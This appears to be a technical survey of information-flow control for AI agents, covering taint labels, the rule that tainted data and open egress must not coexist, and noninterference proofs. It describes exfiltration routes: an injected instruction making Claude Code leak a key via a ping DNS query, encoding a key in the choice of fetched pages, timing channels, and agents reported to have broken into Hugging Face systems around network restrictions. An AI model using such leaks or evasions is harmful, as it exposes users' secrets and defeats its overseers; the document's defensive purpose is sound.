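| Combine files $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ into $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \sigma(s_n)$ |
| Delete file $r$ | $\sigma(r) \leftarrow$ the lowest label |
| Send data from the context, or upload a file | No change |
| Gain administrator rights | Only $\mathcal{P}$ changes |

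No action lowers $\mathcal{T}$, just as no step removes an item from the agent's transcript. Copying a file doesn't change $\mathcal{T}$ because the bytes go from one file to another without passing through the model. An agent can therefore back up a thousand secret files and still have a public context.

Tether includes a file's old label in the join after a write, because some of the old content may survive, but replaces the label after a copy, because the old content is gone. When a command appends to a file, Tether counts the file itself as a source, so its old label carries over.

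A system can handle a write by raising the file's label or by refusing the write. Denning distinguishes places whose label follows their content from places whose label is fixed, where the system has to refuse data with a higher label. Tether's sample policy raises the file's label when the write is to a scratch folder, and refuses a write anywhere else if the context label is higher than the file's. Refusal seems right for files that other programs read, since those programs may not support labels.

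Sending data changes no label because the policy decides before the data leaves. If the policy lets the agent upload a Sensitive file to a local database, the database keeps its old label, and data downloaded from it later takes the database's label. Tether's benchmark policy labels the Postgres database Internal by default, one level below Sensitive, but one of the policy's rules lets Postgres receive Sensitive data. Going by the update rules, uploading a Sensitive file there and downloading it again would lower its label to Internal. *Tether* lists database operations among those it does not yet model, and describes a stricter policy that blocks them. An operator who allows such traffic should label each service at least as high as the most confidential data it may receive.

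### One upload, allowed and then refused

The main example in *Tether* has a company inventory, `data/servers.csv`, labelled Sensitive, and a harmless report, `scratch/report.txt`, labelled Public. The owner wants the agent to use the inventory for local checks and upload reports to GitHub. The policy allows an upload to GitHub only if the join of the context label and the file's label is Public. Steps 1 to 5 come from the paper, and steps 6 and 7 follow from its rules. Each step shows the labels after its command. The inventory stays Sensitive throughout.

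| Step | Command | Context | `report.txt` | `status.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Public | – | Allowed |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over `report.txt` | Public | Sensitive | – | Allowed |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Sensitive | – | Refused |
| 4 | Copy a public template to `status.txt` | Public | Sensitive | Public | Allowed |
| 5 | Upload `status.txt` | Public | Sensitive | Public | Allowed |
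| 6 | Print the inventory on the terminal | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public | Allowed |
| 7 | Upload `status.txt` | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public | Refused |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical. A filter that checks only the command must treat them the same way, so it either blocks the harmless report or lets the inventory out. Tether can distinguish them because the copy in step 2 changed the report's label.

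In step 6 the inventory enters the model's context. The file in step 7 is still public, but the agent writes the upload command and could put part of the inventory in the web address or a header. The policy therefore has to take into account the context's label as well as the file's.

The labels also follow data through intermediate copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label moves with each copy and step 3 fails as before. A monitor that keeps only a log of past events needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. *Tether* makes this comparison with Dogwood, an Amazon tool that checks an agent's actions against its history. With $m$ kinds of copying action, chains of up to $k$ copies need $m + m^2 + \cdots + m^k$ patterns, which is 120 for three kinds of action and four copies. A rule that blocked the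 upload of any file written after a command read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block step 5. The comparison comes from Tether's own developers, but the counting argument doesn't depend on their measurements.

### Why the model's output takes every label

Tether uses a single context label, on the assumption that anything the model writes may contain anything it has read. FIDES, the agent planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same assumption message by message, with a label on each message, tool argument and tool result. Its agent loop runs as follows.

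1. The system prompt and the user's request start with the lowest label unless the operator chooses another.
2. Before each call to the model, FIDES takes the join of the labels of all messages so far, $\ell_{history}$.
3. The model's output gets the label $\ell_{history} \sqcup \ell_{tools}$, where $\ell_{tools}$ is the label of the tool descriptions.
4. If the output is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the output's label. FIDES checks them against the policy and stops the run if the check fails.
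5. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label, the labels of its arguments, and the labels of all stored data that the tool may read.
6. FIDES adds the result to the history and returns to step 2.

Suppose the coding agent reads a public README and a secret log, then writes a comment about the README. The comment counts as secret even if it only repeats a sentence from the README.

This is the right default when nobody can tell which inputs shaped an output, even if it looks wasteful. Every word the model produces can depend on anything in its context. Searching the output for the original text can miss a secret, because *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. It is safer to set a label too high, which loses the agent a permitted action, than too low, which can let a secret leave with a public label that no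 later check will catch.

Denning's join suits this case because it doesn't depend on how a program combines its inputs. The result of any function of $a$ and $b$ gets the join of their labels, whether the function is addition or a neural network that nobody can analyse. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this default may be too cautious, and finer methods try to identify which messages affected the result.

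The label on the tool call itself shows whether a secret influenced the decision to make the call, which the labels on the arguments can miss. In Denning's example, a program sets $b$ to 0 only if $a$ is 0. Anyone who knows that $b$ was not 0 before can look at it afterwards and learn whether $a$ is 0, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an *implicit flow*, as opposed to an *explicit flow*, in which the program copies or computes data from $a$ into $b$. Similarly, an agent that emails a clinic only when a patient's file contains a certain diagnosis reveals the diagnosis even if the email is blank. The label on the call has an effect only if the policy checks it.

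Ordinary programs can limit this kind of taint. Denning describes the Data Mark Machine, an earlier design by Fenton, which raises a label on the program's current position when the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, and restores the previous label when the branch ends. An agent's transcript has no point where the previous label can be restored, because the secret stays in the model's input at every later step.

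### Keeping the context clean with variables

A single secret result can raise the label of the whole context, so FIDES tries to keep such results out of it. When a tool returns, FIDES compares the label of each part of the result with the context label. Parts at or below the context label go into the transcript. FIDES stores any other part, with its label, in a variable outside the model and puts only the variable's name in the transcript, so the context label doesn't change.

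The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call. FIDES replaces the name with the value just before it runs the tool, and the argument carries the value's own label. This resembles the placeholder that a broker gives a program instead of a key, but it works for any content and the label stays attached.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack. The model calls the email tool and gets back only the name `#read_emails_0`. It then passes that name to the Slack tool as the message. The emails reach Slack without the model reading them, and FIDES can check the recipient against the emails' reader set. The context stays public, so the agent can still search the web afterwards.

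If the user wants a summary of the emails, FIDES can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools and store its answer in a new variable. This adapts Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model uses the tools and another handles content the first must not see. The second model's provider must be permitted to read the emails.

Variables don't help when the agent's next step depends on the secret's content. An agent told to complete today's items on a to-do list has to open the variable holding the list to choose its actions, and the context then takes the variable's label for the rest of the run. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must call a planning tool before it opens a variable. In that call, it must explain why it needs the content and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards. This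 gives it a reason to leave the variable closed when it can manage without the content.

Once the Prudentia agent opens one variable without the user vouching for its content, it opens all the others too. This makes sense for Prudentia because its variables hide only untrusted data, and the context is already untrusted by then. It would be a mistake with reader sets, because each further variable can remove more readers.

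Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted injection attacks. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policy checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. So, at least in this benchmark, variables recover some of the task completion lost to labels. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes with variable names.

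### Summaries

A summary takes the label of everything the model read to write it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this rule to the output of the tool-less model in its agent, also called SPA, so processing a secret document can't make its contents less confidential.

The same applies when a framework replaces a long transcript with a summary. The new transcript should start with the old context label, because resetting the label would let routine summarization clear the taint.

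*SafeFlow* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, accepts a model's explanation as evidence for adding a label but never for removing one. A model therefore can't remove a summary's label by judging that nothing secret remains in it. This is a good precaution, because injected text could otherwise cause the model to classify a secret as harmless.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives a model more authority. Ordinary code tracks which sensitive records the agent has encountered. When the agent tries to send something, a separate model call checks the proposed message against those records for paraphrases and coded references. The paper claims that this guarantees confidentiality however the agent interpreted its task, because the agent can't influence the surrounding code. That seems too strong, since the check relies on a model recognising the disguised secret. The list of records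 is still useful, because with it the checker has specific secrets to look for.

### Memory between sessions

Long-term memory can separate a secret from its label. Suppose the agent reads a customer's complaint on Monday and saves a note about the illness it mentions. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty, public context. If the memory stored the note without its label, the agent treats the note as public and is allowed to send it anywhere.

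Girrens and Wang avoid this by storing each saved result in three parts.

| Part | What it holds | When SPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The result itself | While carrying out a plan that retrieves it |
| Label | Its confidentiality and trust labels | When checking the plan |
| Description | Its data format, purpose and meaning, and the request that produced it | When the model writes a new plan |

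The model writes the whole plan for a request before any tool runs, and it sees only the descriptions. If the plan needs Monday's note, it must include an explicit retrieval step, which restores the value's stored label. SPA joins this label with the label of any condition the step depends on. A step that runs only if a secret value is above 100 therefore counts as secret, which covers the implicit flows Denning describes.

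The model could usually still find what it needed when the values were hidden. Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier request had saved the necessary item, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. Counting items the agent failed to save as misses lowers these figures to 80.1% and 73.4%.

However, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because the trust labels stopped SPA from using outside data in actions that require trusted input, so it is hard to tell how much the confidentiality labels alone would reduce it. The experiment also provides little evidence about security across sessions. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack barely tests delayed use of stored data.

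SPA's descriptions include the user's earlier request, which may contain a secret. FIDES treats user messages as public by default, so a key a developer pastes into the chat is wrongly labeled public at the start. Both designs let the operator set a higher label for requests, and an operator whose users paste credentials or personal data should do so.

Files need the same care as memory. Tether's starting labels come from patterns in file paths. If the monitor rebuilt its map from those patterns at the start of each session, it would label `scratch/report.txt` Public again on Tuesday, even though the file still contained the inventory. The monitor has to save the map when a session ends, and the label should move with the file if someone transfers it to another machine.

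*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines finished runs for influence that passed through memory, sub-agents or the model's intermediate decisions. It tracks untrusted text, though secrets can travel by the same routes. An audit like this can reveal a missing label, but only after the data has left the system.

### Sub-agents

Many agents delegate part of a task to a sub-agent with its own context. The request comes from the parent's context, so it carries the parent's label. The sub-agent's label then rises with whatever it reads, and its answer carries that label back to the parent.

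In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can return a labelled result that the parent agent may pass on without reading. The result works like a FIDES variable, and inspecting it raises the parent's own label. Unlike the second model in the dual-LLM pattern, which has no tools, the sub-agent may use tools, but the label rules restrict which ones it can call after it has read restricted data. For instance, it could search a customer database and save its findings to a protected file while the parent's context stays public.

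Agents also exchange data through shared documents and search indexes, so *SafeFlow* copies labels with every retrieval and every message between agents. *Tether* leaves sub-agents to future work. Its file labels would catch a secret that one agent writes to a file and another reads, but it has only one context label. Sharing that label among several agents would be safe, but a secret read by one agent would restrict all the others.

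How far a label spreads depends partly on how the system is put together. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of agents, the links between them and the tools each one has. In its simulations, some features of the network correlated very strongly with the loss of usefulness (rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value). The exact figure may not carry over to real agents, but the results suggest deciding which agent gets which tools before working on finer labels.

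### File names, sizes and counts

A secret can also move from a file's content into metadata. A script might read the payment key and create an empty folder with the key as its name. The script prints nothing and writes to no file, but anyone who lists the parent folder sees the key.

Tether's rule for creating a file covers this case. The new item's metadata is labeled with the join of the context label, the label on its location and the labels of all files that the creating process has read. In the example, the folder's name is as secret as the key. Listing the folder counts as a read and raises the context label accordingly. If the agent copies a public file into the folder, the copy is secret too because its path contains the key.

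Tether likewise treats anything a process prints as possibly revealing any file the process has read. Counting the lines in the inventory therefore makes the context Sensitive, even though the command prints only a number. This is often stricter than necessary, but a monitor limited to system calls can't distinguish a harmless line count from a number that encodes part of the file.

FIDES relies on tools to label their results correctly. An email tool can label each field separately, so if a message has a secret body and a public subject line, FIDES hides only the body. If that subject line contains a patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis enters the context labeled as public. A tool can also label a list as public and its items as secret. FIDES then hides each item behind a variable, but the model can still count the variables. The number of items may itself be secret, as with a list of a patient's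 positive test results.

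## The rule that tainted data and open egress must not coexist

Once the context, files and memory carry labels, an agent system can act on those labels. The strictest way to do so is the coexistence rule, which lets an agent hold a secret or have a way out, but never both at once. The rule greatly limits the agent's freedom, but it gives a stronger guarantee than any check on individual messages can, and that guarantee holds even if the model is trying to leak the secret.

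### Stating the rule

Let $E(s)$ be the set of egress actions enabled in agent state $s$, and let $D(e,s)$ be all the data that action $e$ could draw on in that state. Write $\lambda_s(d)$ for the label of data $d$. The rule is

$$\text{for every reachable } s,\ \text{every } e \in E(s) \text{ and every } d \in D(e,s): \quad \lambda_s(d) = \text{public}$$

An egress action must be switched off if anything it could draw on is tainted. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it, whatever the model outputs along the way. The rule is an *invariant*, so it must hold at the start and every permitted step must preserve it.

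With reader sets, everyone who could observe $e$ must be a permitted reader of $d$. The coding agent could then hold the payment key and still call the payment service, as long as nobody else can observe the call.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a very similar rule in the 1970s for military computers that stored documents of several classifications. Their model bans "writing down". If a program has one document open for reading and another open for writing, the second document's classification must be at least as high as the first's. The coexistence rule also restricts what a program may have open at the same time, with the outside world treated as the lowest classification.

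Recent agent designs build on the same idea. Girrens and Wang name Bell and LaPadula's model as the basis for confidentiality rules in agents, and the sample policy in *Tether* forbids writing data to a lower security level. A theorem in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* states that once an agent has read a protected record, nothing it derives from its context may go to a public destination.

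The original rule needs one change for agents. In Bell and LaPadula's model it depends on which files are open, but closing a secret file doesn't remove its text from an agent's context, so the rule has to depend on the context's label instead. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses a programming library that works this way.

### What an egress action could draw on

The context is always part of $D(e,s)$ because the model uses it to write the call. Even when the call's text is fixed, the context can still affect whether and when the model makes it.

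But a clean context is not enough when a tool can send a file the model hasn't read. The upload program in the inventory example reads the report directly from disk, so the report also belongs to $D(e,s)$. A rule based only on the context would allow the upload, including the inventory copied into the report.

The sample policy in *Tether* therefore checks the context's label together with the file's, but its network rule covers only file uploads. *Tether* treats a request that carries text from the context and no file as a different action. The sample policy allows any action that no rule matches, so it lets these requests through. The complete policy adds rules for them, and anyone who adapts the sample policy should add them too.

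The amount of data in $D(e,s)$ depends on the tool. A web fetch that accepts only an address can draw only on the context. A shell with a network connection can draw on every file it can read, so the network must stay off if even one of those files is tainted.

An operator can relax the rule by moving tainted files to a place the shell can't read. Alternatively, the system can treat "upload the report" and "upload the status page" as separate actions, each with its own data. The second option requires a monitor that determines which files a command reads before anything leaves the machine. *Tether* runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy until the policy allows them.

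The monitor must also check the label of any variable named in a call to an egress tool. Otherwise, the tool could send any variable the agent has.

### Closing egress or refusing the read

Suppose the coding agent has a public context and a working web fetch, and requests access to a log that contains customers' names. If the system allowed this, the context would become tainted while the fetch was still available. The system can enforce the rule in two ways.

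One option is to close egress before the read. The system disables the fetch tool, cuts the shell's network connection and stops any background process or queued message that could still carry data out, and then opens the log. Closing egress after the read would leave a moment when the agent has both the secret and a way out. Costa and colleagues note that current models can propose several tool calls to run in parallel. If one of those calls reads a secret, the system should run the batch one call at a time, so that no outbound call is still running when the read begins.

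The other is to refuse the read. The agent gets an error and keeps its web access. This preserves the rule as long as the refused action has no effect. *Tether* proves that a denied action under its monitor leaves every label and the agent's privileges unchanged.

The better choice depends on what the task still needs. If the agent needs both documentation and the log, it should fetch the documentation first, then give up web access before reading the log. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design guidelines, describes this sequence, in which an agent can start with internet access and then make a one-way switch that disables communication when it turns to internal systems.

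### Opening egress again

*APPA* (2026), which concerns agents that recover from blocked calls, proves that no further read, even of public data, can clear a block caused by a raised label. Clearing the block requires an explicit ruling from an authorised party or a step that relabels the data.

Without such an exception, the system must erase all tainted state before it enables egress again. This includes variables, working files, notes in memory, running processes and the transcript from the point where the agent read the secret. The original log can stay where it is if no egress tool can reach it.

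Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. Starting one clears the transcript but not long-term memory or files, so an operator who relies on new sessions must also clear those stores or block the new session from accessing them.

Erasure also removes what the agent has learned. If the agent worked out from the log why the payment test fails, that conclusion is tainted too. The agent has to deliver it to a permitted reader before erasure, for example by writing a patch to a folder that the developer can open and the egress tools can't.

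### What the rule guarantees

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference* in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. For an agent, noninterference means that what an outsider observes would be the same if the secrets were different.

Split the agent state into a public part $p$ and a tainted part $h$. Let $O(p,h)$ be the sequence of actions an outsider observes when the agent starts with $p$ and $h$. Noninterference in full would be

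$$O(p,h_1) = O(p,h_2) \quad \text{for all } p, h_1, h_2$$

The coexistence rule gives slightly less than this. Either the two sequences are equal, or one of them is the beginning of the other.

To see why, we call the agent *open* while it has egress and *closed* while it doesn't. We compare two runs that start open, with the same public part and different secrets. The model's outputs are partly random, so we fix its random choices for the open phases in advance. The same input then always gives the same output in those phases.

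The proof is by induction on the number $n$ of steps the agent takes while open. The claim is that after $n$ of these steps, if both runs get that far, their public parts are the same and the outsider has seen the same things in both. This is true for $n = 0$ because the runs start with the same public part and the outsider has seen nothing.

Suppose the claim is true after $n$ steps and both runs are open. By the rule, the context is public, so the model has the same input in both runs and proposes the same action, which is one of four kinds.

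1. **Egress.** By the rule, everything the action could draw on is public, and so it is the same in both runs. The outsider receives the same message and sends the same reply.
2. **Work on public data**, such as reading a public file. The result is the same in both runs.
3. **Moving tainted data unread**, such as copying a secret file. This changes only $h$.
4. **A request to read a secret.** Both runs make it at the same step. If the system refuses, both get the same error. If it closes egress, the outsider sees nothing more for now. The model may then behave very differently in the two runs, but it can't write to anything public. When the system erases the tainted state and reopens egress, each run continues from the public part it had before.

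So the claim still holds after the next step if both runs reach that step. If one run never reopens egress, the outsider sees its sequence stop while the other continues, and the shorter sequence matches the start of the longer one.

The argument depends on all the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every secret, and everything derived from it, has the right label, and the labels don't themselves depend on secrets | A key in a file that nobody listed enters the context as public |
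| The list of sinks is complete | The system closes the web fetch but leaves another way out open |
| Only public data determines when the agent reads a secret | A scheduler interrupts the agent's browsing whenever a positive test result arrives, and the pause reveals the result |
| The agent writes to no public store while tainted | The agent leaves part of a key in a public file and publishes the file in the next open phase |
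| Erasure is complete | A note in memory carries the secret into the next open phase |
| The monitor sees every action, and the agent can't alter it | The agent switches egress back on |
| Outside replies depend only on what the outsider has received | The agent gets different replies in the two runs and acts on them |

The list of sinks is particularly easy to get wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read an API key and run `ping`, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but not `ping`. To find the machine's address, `ping` sent a DNS query containing the key, and the attacker's server received it.

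No log of a single run can confirm the guarantee, because noninterference compares two runs.

### Timing and silence

The proof covers what the agent sends but not when it sends it. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens. The secret affects what the model does in a closed phase, so it can also affect how long the phase lasts. An outsider who sees one web request at noon and the next at 12:10 can estimate the length of the phase.

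If the outsider can tell apart 256 different lengths of closed phase, each phase can carry 8 bits. A key of 40 characters from a 64-character alphabet contains at most 240 bits, so 30 phases would be enough to send it. The length of a phase can also affect the content of later requests. If the agent reads a news page after egress reopens, what it finds depends on the time, and its later requests may depend on what it finds.

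An agent can also leak information by staying silent. If it finishes its private work only when the log contains a certain name, then whether it comes back reveals whether the name is there.

Both leaks disappear if the system sets the timetable instead of the model. For example, every closed phase could last exactly ten minutes, after which the system stops whatever is running, erases the tainted state and reopens egress. Tasks that finished early would then have to wait, and tasks that needed longer would never finish. A simpler solution is never to reopen egress in the same run. The outsider then sees only what happens before the model reads the secret, so the model can't use the secret to shape the timing of those events.

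*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same problem with ordinary programs. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson's conditions closely resemble the coexistence rule. The program must keep no memory between calls, and it may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. For an agent, this means a closed phase may use an untrusted sub-agent or tool server only if that component has no egress either.

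Lampson's list of possible leaks includes files, messages, the bill for running the program, and the program's effect on the machine's speed. In one of his examples, a program leaks data by opening files for reading. If the system won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, a second program can tell whether the file is in use by trying to write to it. With three such files, the first program can send a stream of bits. An agent might do something similar with a shared rate limit or the number of tokens on an invoice.

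Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a serious problem for the assumption that the list of sinks is complete. He also mentions an easier alternative, accepting some leakage and limiting its size, which seems realistic for most agents. A limit of three closed phases per run, with 256 distinguishable lengths, would cap this timing channel at 24 bits. The right limit depends on the secret, since 24 bits is more than enough to reveal a diagnosis but far too little to leak a key.

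### What an argument check misses

Many systems use a weaker rule, the argument check. The agent may hold secrets while egress is open, and the system checks only the label of the data in each outbound call. FIDES's confidentiality policy works this way, using sets of permitted readers as labels.

Such a check allows the following leak. Suppose the coding agent has stored the addresses of 64 public documentation pages in variables, as FIDES can do with material from the web. It then opens the file with the payment key, so its context becomes secret. Next it fetches one page for each character of the key, with each of the 64 pages standing for a different character. Every address comes from a variable with a public label, so every argument passes the check. After 40 requests, whoever runs the documentation site can read a 40-character key from the server's log. The coexistence rule would have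 blocked the first request, because the context was already tainted.

FIDES puts a secret label on the call itself, so an operator could write a policy that also tests that label. If the policy applied to every egress tool, it would amount to the coexistence rule for the context.

Costa and colleagues are clear about what their approach protects. Their result is that an agent loop with taint tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, a property from earlier research on ordinary programs. Take the sequence of tool calls that a run actually made, and let $g$ be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two data stores have the same public contents. For a run that starts from any store $d_1$, explicit secrecy requires that

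$$\text{for every } d_2 \text{ with } d_1 =_L d_2: \quad g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

In other words, repeating the same calls on data with different secrets would not change the public results. Costa and colleagues give an equivalent definition in terms of knowledge, in which an observer can't use the public results to rule out any possible secret.

The leak through the documentation pages satisfies explicit secrecy, because repeating the same 40 requests with a different key in the file produces the same entries in the server's log. It violates noninterference, because an agent that had read a different key would have fetched different pages. Explicit secrecy holds the choice of calls fixed, so it doesn't rule out leaks through that choice.

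Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of calls may learn something from it, but describe this information as limited. A single call carries only 6 bits in the example, but the leaked information adds up over a long run unless the system also limits the number of calls.

They consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. To enforce it, they argue, a system would essentially have to forbid every tool that may write publicly once any tool that may read a secret has run. This fairly describes the coexistence rule without erasure. The objection is reasonable for an office assistant, which routinely reads private mail and sends messages.

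Costa and colleagues add that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in phone apps, also settled for explicit secrecy. This precedent is less reassuring for agents, because somebody has to write code to make a phone app leak data through its choice of actions, whereas a few sentences of injected text might be enough to make a capable model leak data this way.

### The rule as an axiom

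Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, enforce a strict version of the coexistence rule with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. Their system records which network zone a session is in, whether the session is tainted, and its privilege level. One axiom makes the session permanently tainted when the agent reads sensitive data. Another bars a tainted session from the public network:

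$$s.T = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; s'.Z \neq Z_{outer}$$

Here $s.T$ records whether the session is tainted now, and $s'.Z$ is its network zone after the proposed action. Ordinary code translates each action into constraints. The solver combines them with the current state and the axioms, and the system blocks the action if they can't all be true.

In the main demonstration, Wu and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 try to get confidential data out of a simulated company network. The attempt took 12 rounds.

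- **Rounds 1 to 3.** The agent tried to contact the internet from the internal network. A separate axiom blocked this, so the agent switched to the public network, which was allowed because it had read nothing sensitive.
- **Rounds 4 to 6.** The agent asked for the confidential database, which only sessions on the internal network may read. It moved back inside and read the database, and the session became tainted.
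- **Rounds 7 to 12.** The agent asked to return to the public network. The request required $s'.Z = Z_{outer}$ and the axiom required the opposite, so the solver found a contradiction. After further attempts, the agent gave up.

Wu and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, and one run with one model is weak evidence about attacks in general. The solver's reasoning is more persuasive because the contradiction follows from the taint and the requested zone, so an agent can't avoid it by rewording the request.

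They also prove by induction that every reachable state satisfies the axioms. The proof assumes that the monitor checks every action, that the agent can't change the axioms, and that each action exactly matches its formal description. It doesn't establish noninterference, which needs further assumptions about erasure, public stores and the choice of when to read.

The assumption about formal descriptions is the hardest to meet. When the solver finds that the constraints can all be true, it has shown only that some outcome would satisfy the axioms. If the description of "run this script" doesn't specify which network the script uses, the solver can pick a harmless one. The proof works only if the encoding determines the outcome completely.

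The axiom also blocks only the ways out that it lists. None of the five axioms in the demonstration prevents a tainted session from writing to an internal file that another job later publishes. Wu and colleagues admit that their method proves compliance with the written axioms, not safety in general, and they exclude side channels.

A developer can also establish an invariant before an agent runs. *Tether* gives the example of using a proof assistant to verify that the agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file.

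### Rules that allow secrets and egress together

The best-known practical rules for agents are less strict. Willison objects only to the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta drew on his advice for its Rule of Two, under which an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check.

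| What the agent has | Coexistence rule | Willison's rule | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets and egress, trusted content only | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Secrets and untrusted content, no egress | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the agent can't change state either |
| Untrusted content and egress, no secrets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| All three at once | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only with supervision |

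Meta's rule is stricter in one respect because it covers damage as well as leaks. The coexistence rule would not stop injected text from making an offline agent delete a database.

The main argument for allowing secrets and egress together is that many useful jobs need both. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that changes production systems at a scale where human approval would be impractical. Meta's solution filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. In another example, an email assistant reads only messages from trusted senders and can then reply freely. The coexistence rule would stop both agents from doing their jobs unless it had exceptions.

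Concentrating on injection also makes sense because it is the best-documented cause of leaks. An attacker who can't get text into the context can't tell the agent what to steal or where to send it. Costa and colleagues used similar reasoning in their benchmark. For five tools, including those for email and chat messages, they allowed a call that failed the confidentiality check if no untrusted content had influenced it. Their task-completion results therefore come from a policy that lets secrets leave when the context is trusted.

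The argument for the stricter rule is that it's hard to guarantee an agent reads only trustworthy content, and that even an agent that does can leak secrets. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the harmful prompt came from the user, whose instructions an agent normally trusts. An attacker can take over a friend's email account, and a colleague can forward a stranger's message. Meta also cautions that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as pasting a key into a public bug report.

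*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a system should block forbidden flows whatever their cause. Its discussion of a July 2026 attack supports this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal evaluations with some safeguards turned off. No outside attacker directed them, so a rule that depends on spotting untrusted content would not reliably catch behaviour like this. The attack also shows that egress is difficult to close, because the agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages, which forwarded their requests.

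The coexistence rule is the better choice for secrets whose exposure would do great harm, such as patient records and publishing credentials, and for tasks that can finish their web research before the private work begins. An email assistant that has to read and reply all day can't follow it without exceptions. For such an agent, Meta's rule is a sensible minimum.

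## Reducing over-tainting and permitting chosen releases

Some exceptions to the coexistence rule correct a label that is higher than necessary, such as when an email assistant has read a secret message but its reply doesn't use any information from it. Others allow a secret to be released because the user wants a particular person to have it.

### One private email

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to answer ten emails. The first is from her doctor and contains a test result that only the two of them may read. Once the assistant opens it, the context and everything the model writes afterwards carry a label with that restriction. The assistant can no longer confirm lunch with a friend or decline an invitation, although neither reply has anything to do with the test. This is *label creep*, in which more and more data becomes tainted until the agent can do little.

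Over-tainting comes from the safe default of giving each output the labels of everything the model has read. Hiding results in variables delays the problem, but an email assistant has to read a message to answer it. It could start a fresh context for each message, which works when the messages are unrelated but not when a reply draws on several of them.

Gregory and colleagues tested how much this kind of design can achieve by simulating teams of agents that passed results to one another, with no language model and no way to lower a label. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them secret, that share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents that needed each other's results were linked directly. Dividing the work among more agents lowered the share,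 but in the layouts that benefited most, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the secret tools to only a few agents also lowered it.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss and that systems need a way to lower labels. Random task graphs are a poor guide to how much a real assistant would lose, but the conclusion seems right, because a step that needs the result of a secret step inherits that step's label in any layout.

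### Removing the inputs that don't matter

A more direct remedy is to find out which inputs influenced an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem, because nobody can inspect a model, as they could a program, to see which outputs depend on which inputs. Changing what the model reads can avoid part of this problem.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for a smaller set of inputs leading the model to a similar answer. The system generates the answer again from that set alone and gives the new answer only those inputs' labels. If Alice's assistant writes the same lunch confirmation without the doctor's email, the confirmation doesn't need the email's label.

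Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions of their method. One puts retrieved documents into the prompt, and the other uses a *k*-nearest-neighbours language model, which adjusts its predictions with similar passages from a store of text. The comparison method asked the model to predict the right label for its output. In an agent setting, they report that their method improved on this in more than 85% of cases by assigning a more permissive label.

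The search can be slow. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls per answer with four to six levels of label, because it may have to try every combination of levels. The paper also points out that the method covers how to label a final response but not how to carry labels through a series of tool calls.

Before each step, a screener in the RTBAS system makes one pass over the transcript and marks the parts that the next reply or tool call needs. RTBAS blanks out the rest, and the output takes the labels of what remains. If a call would still break the policy, RTBAS asks the user. The screener is either a second language model or a neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much worse a model would predict an output word without a given input word.

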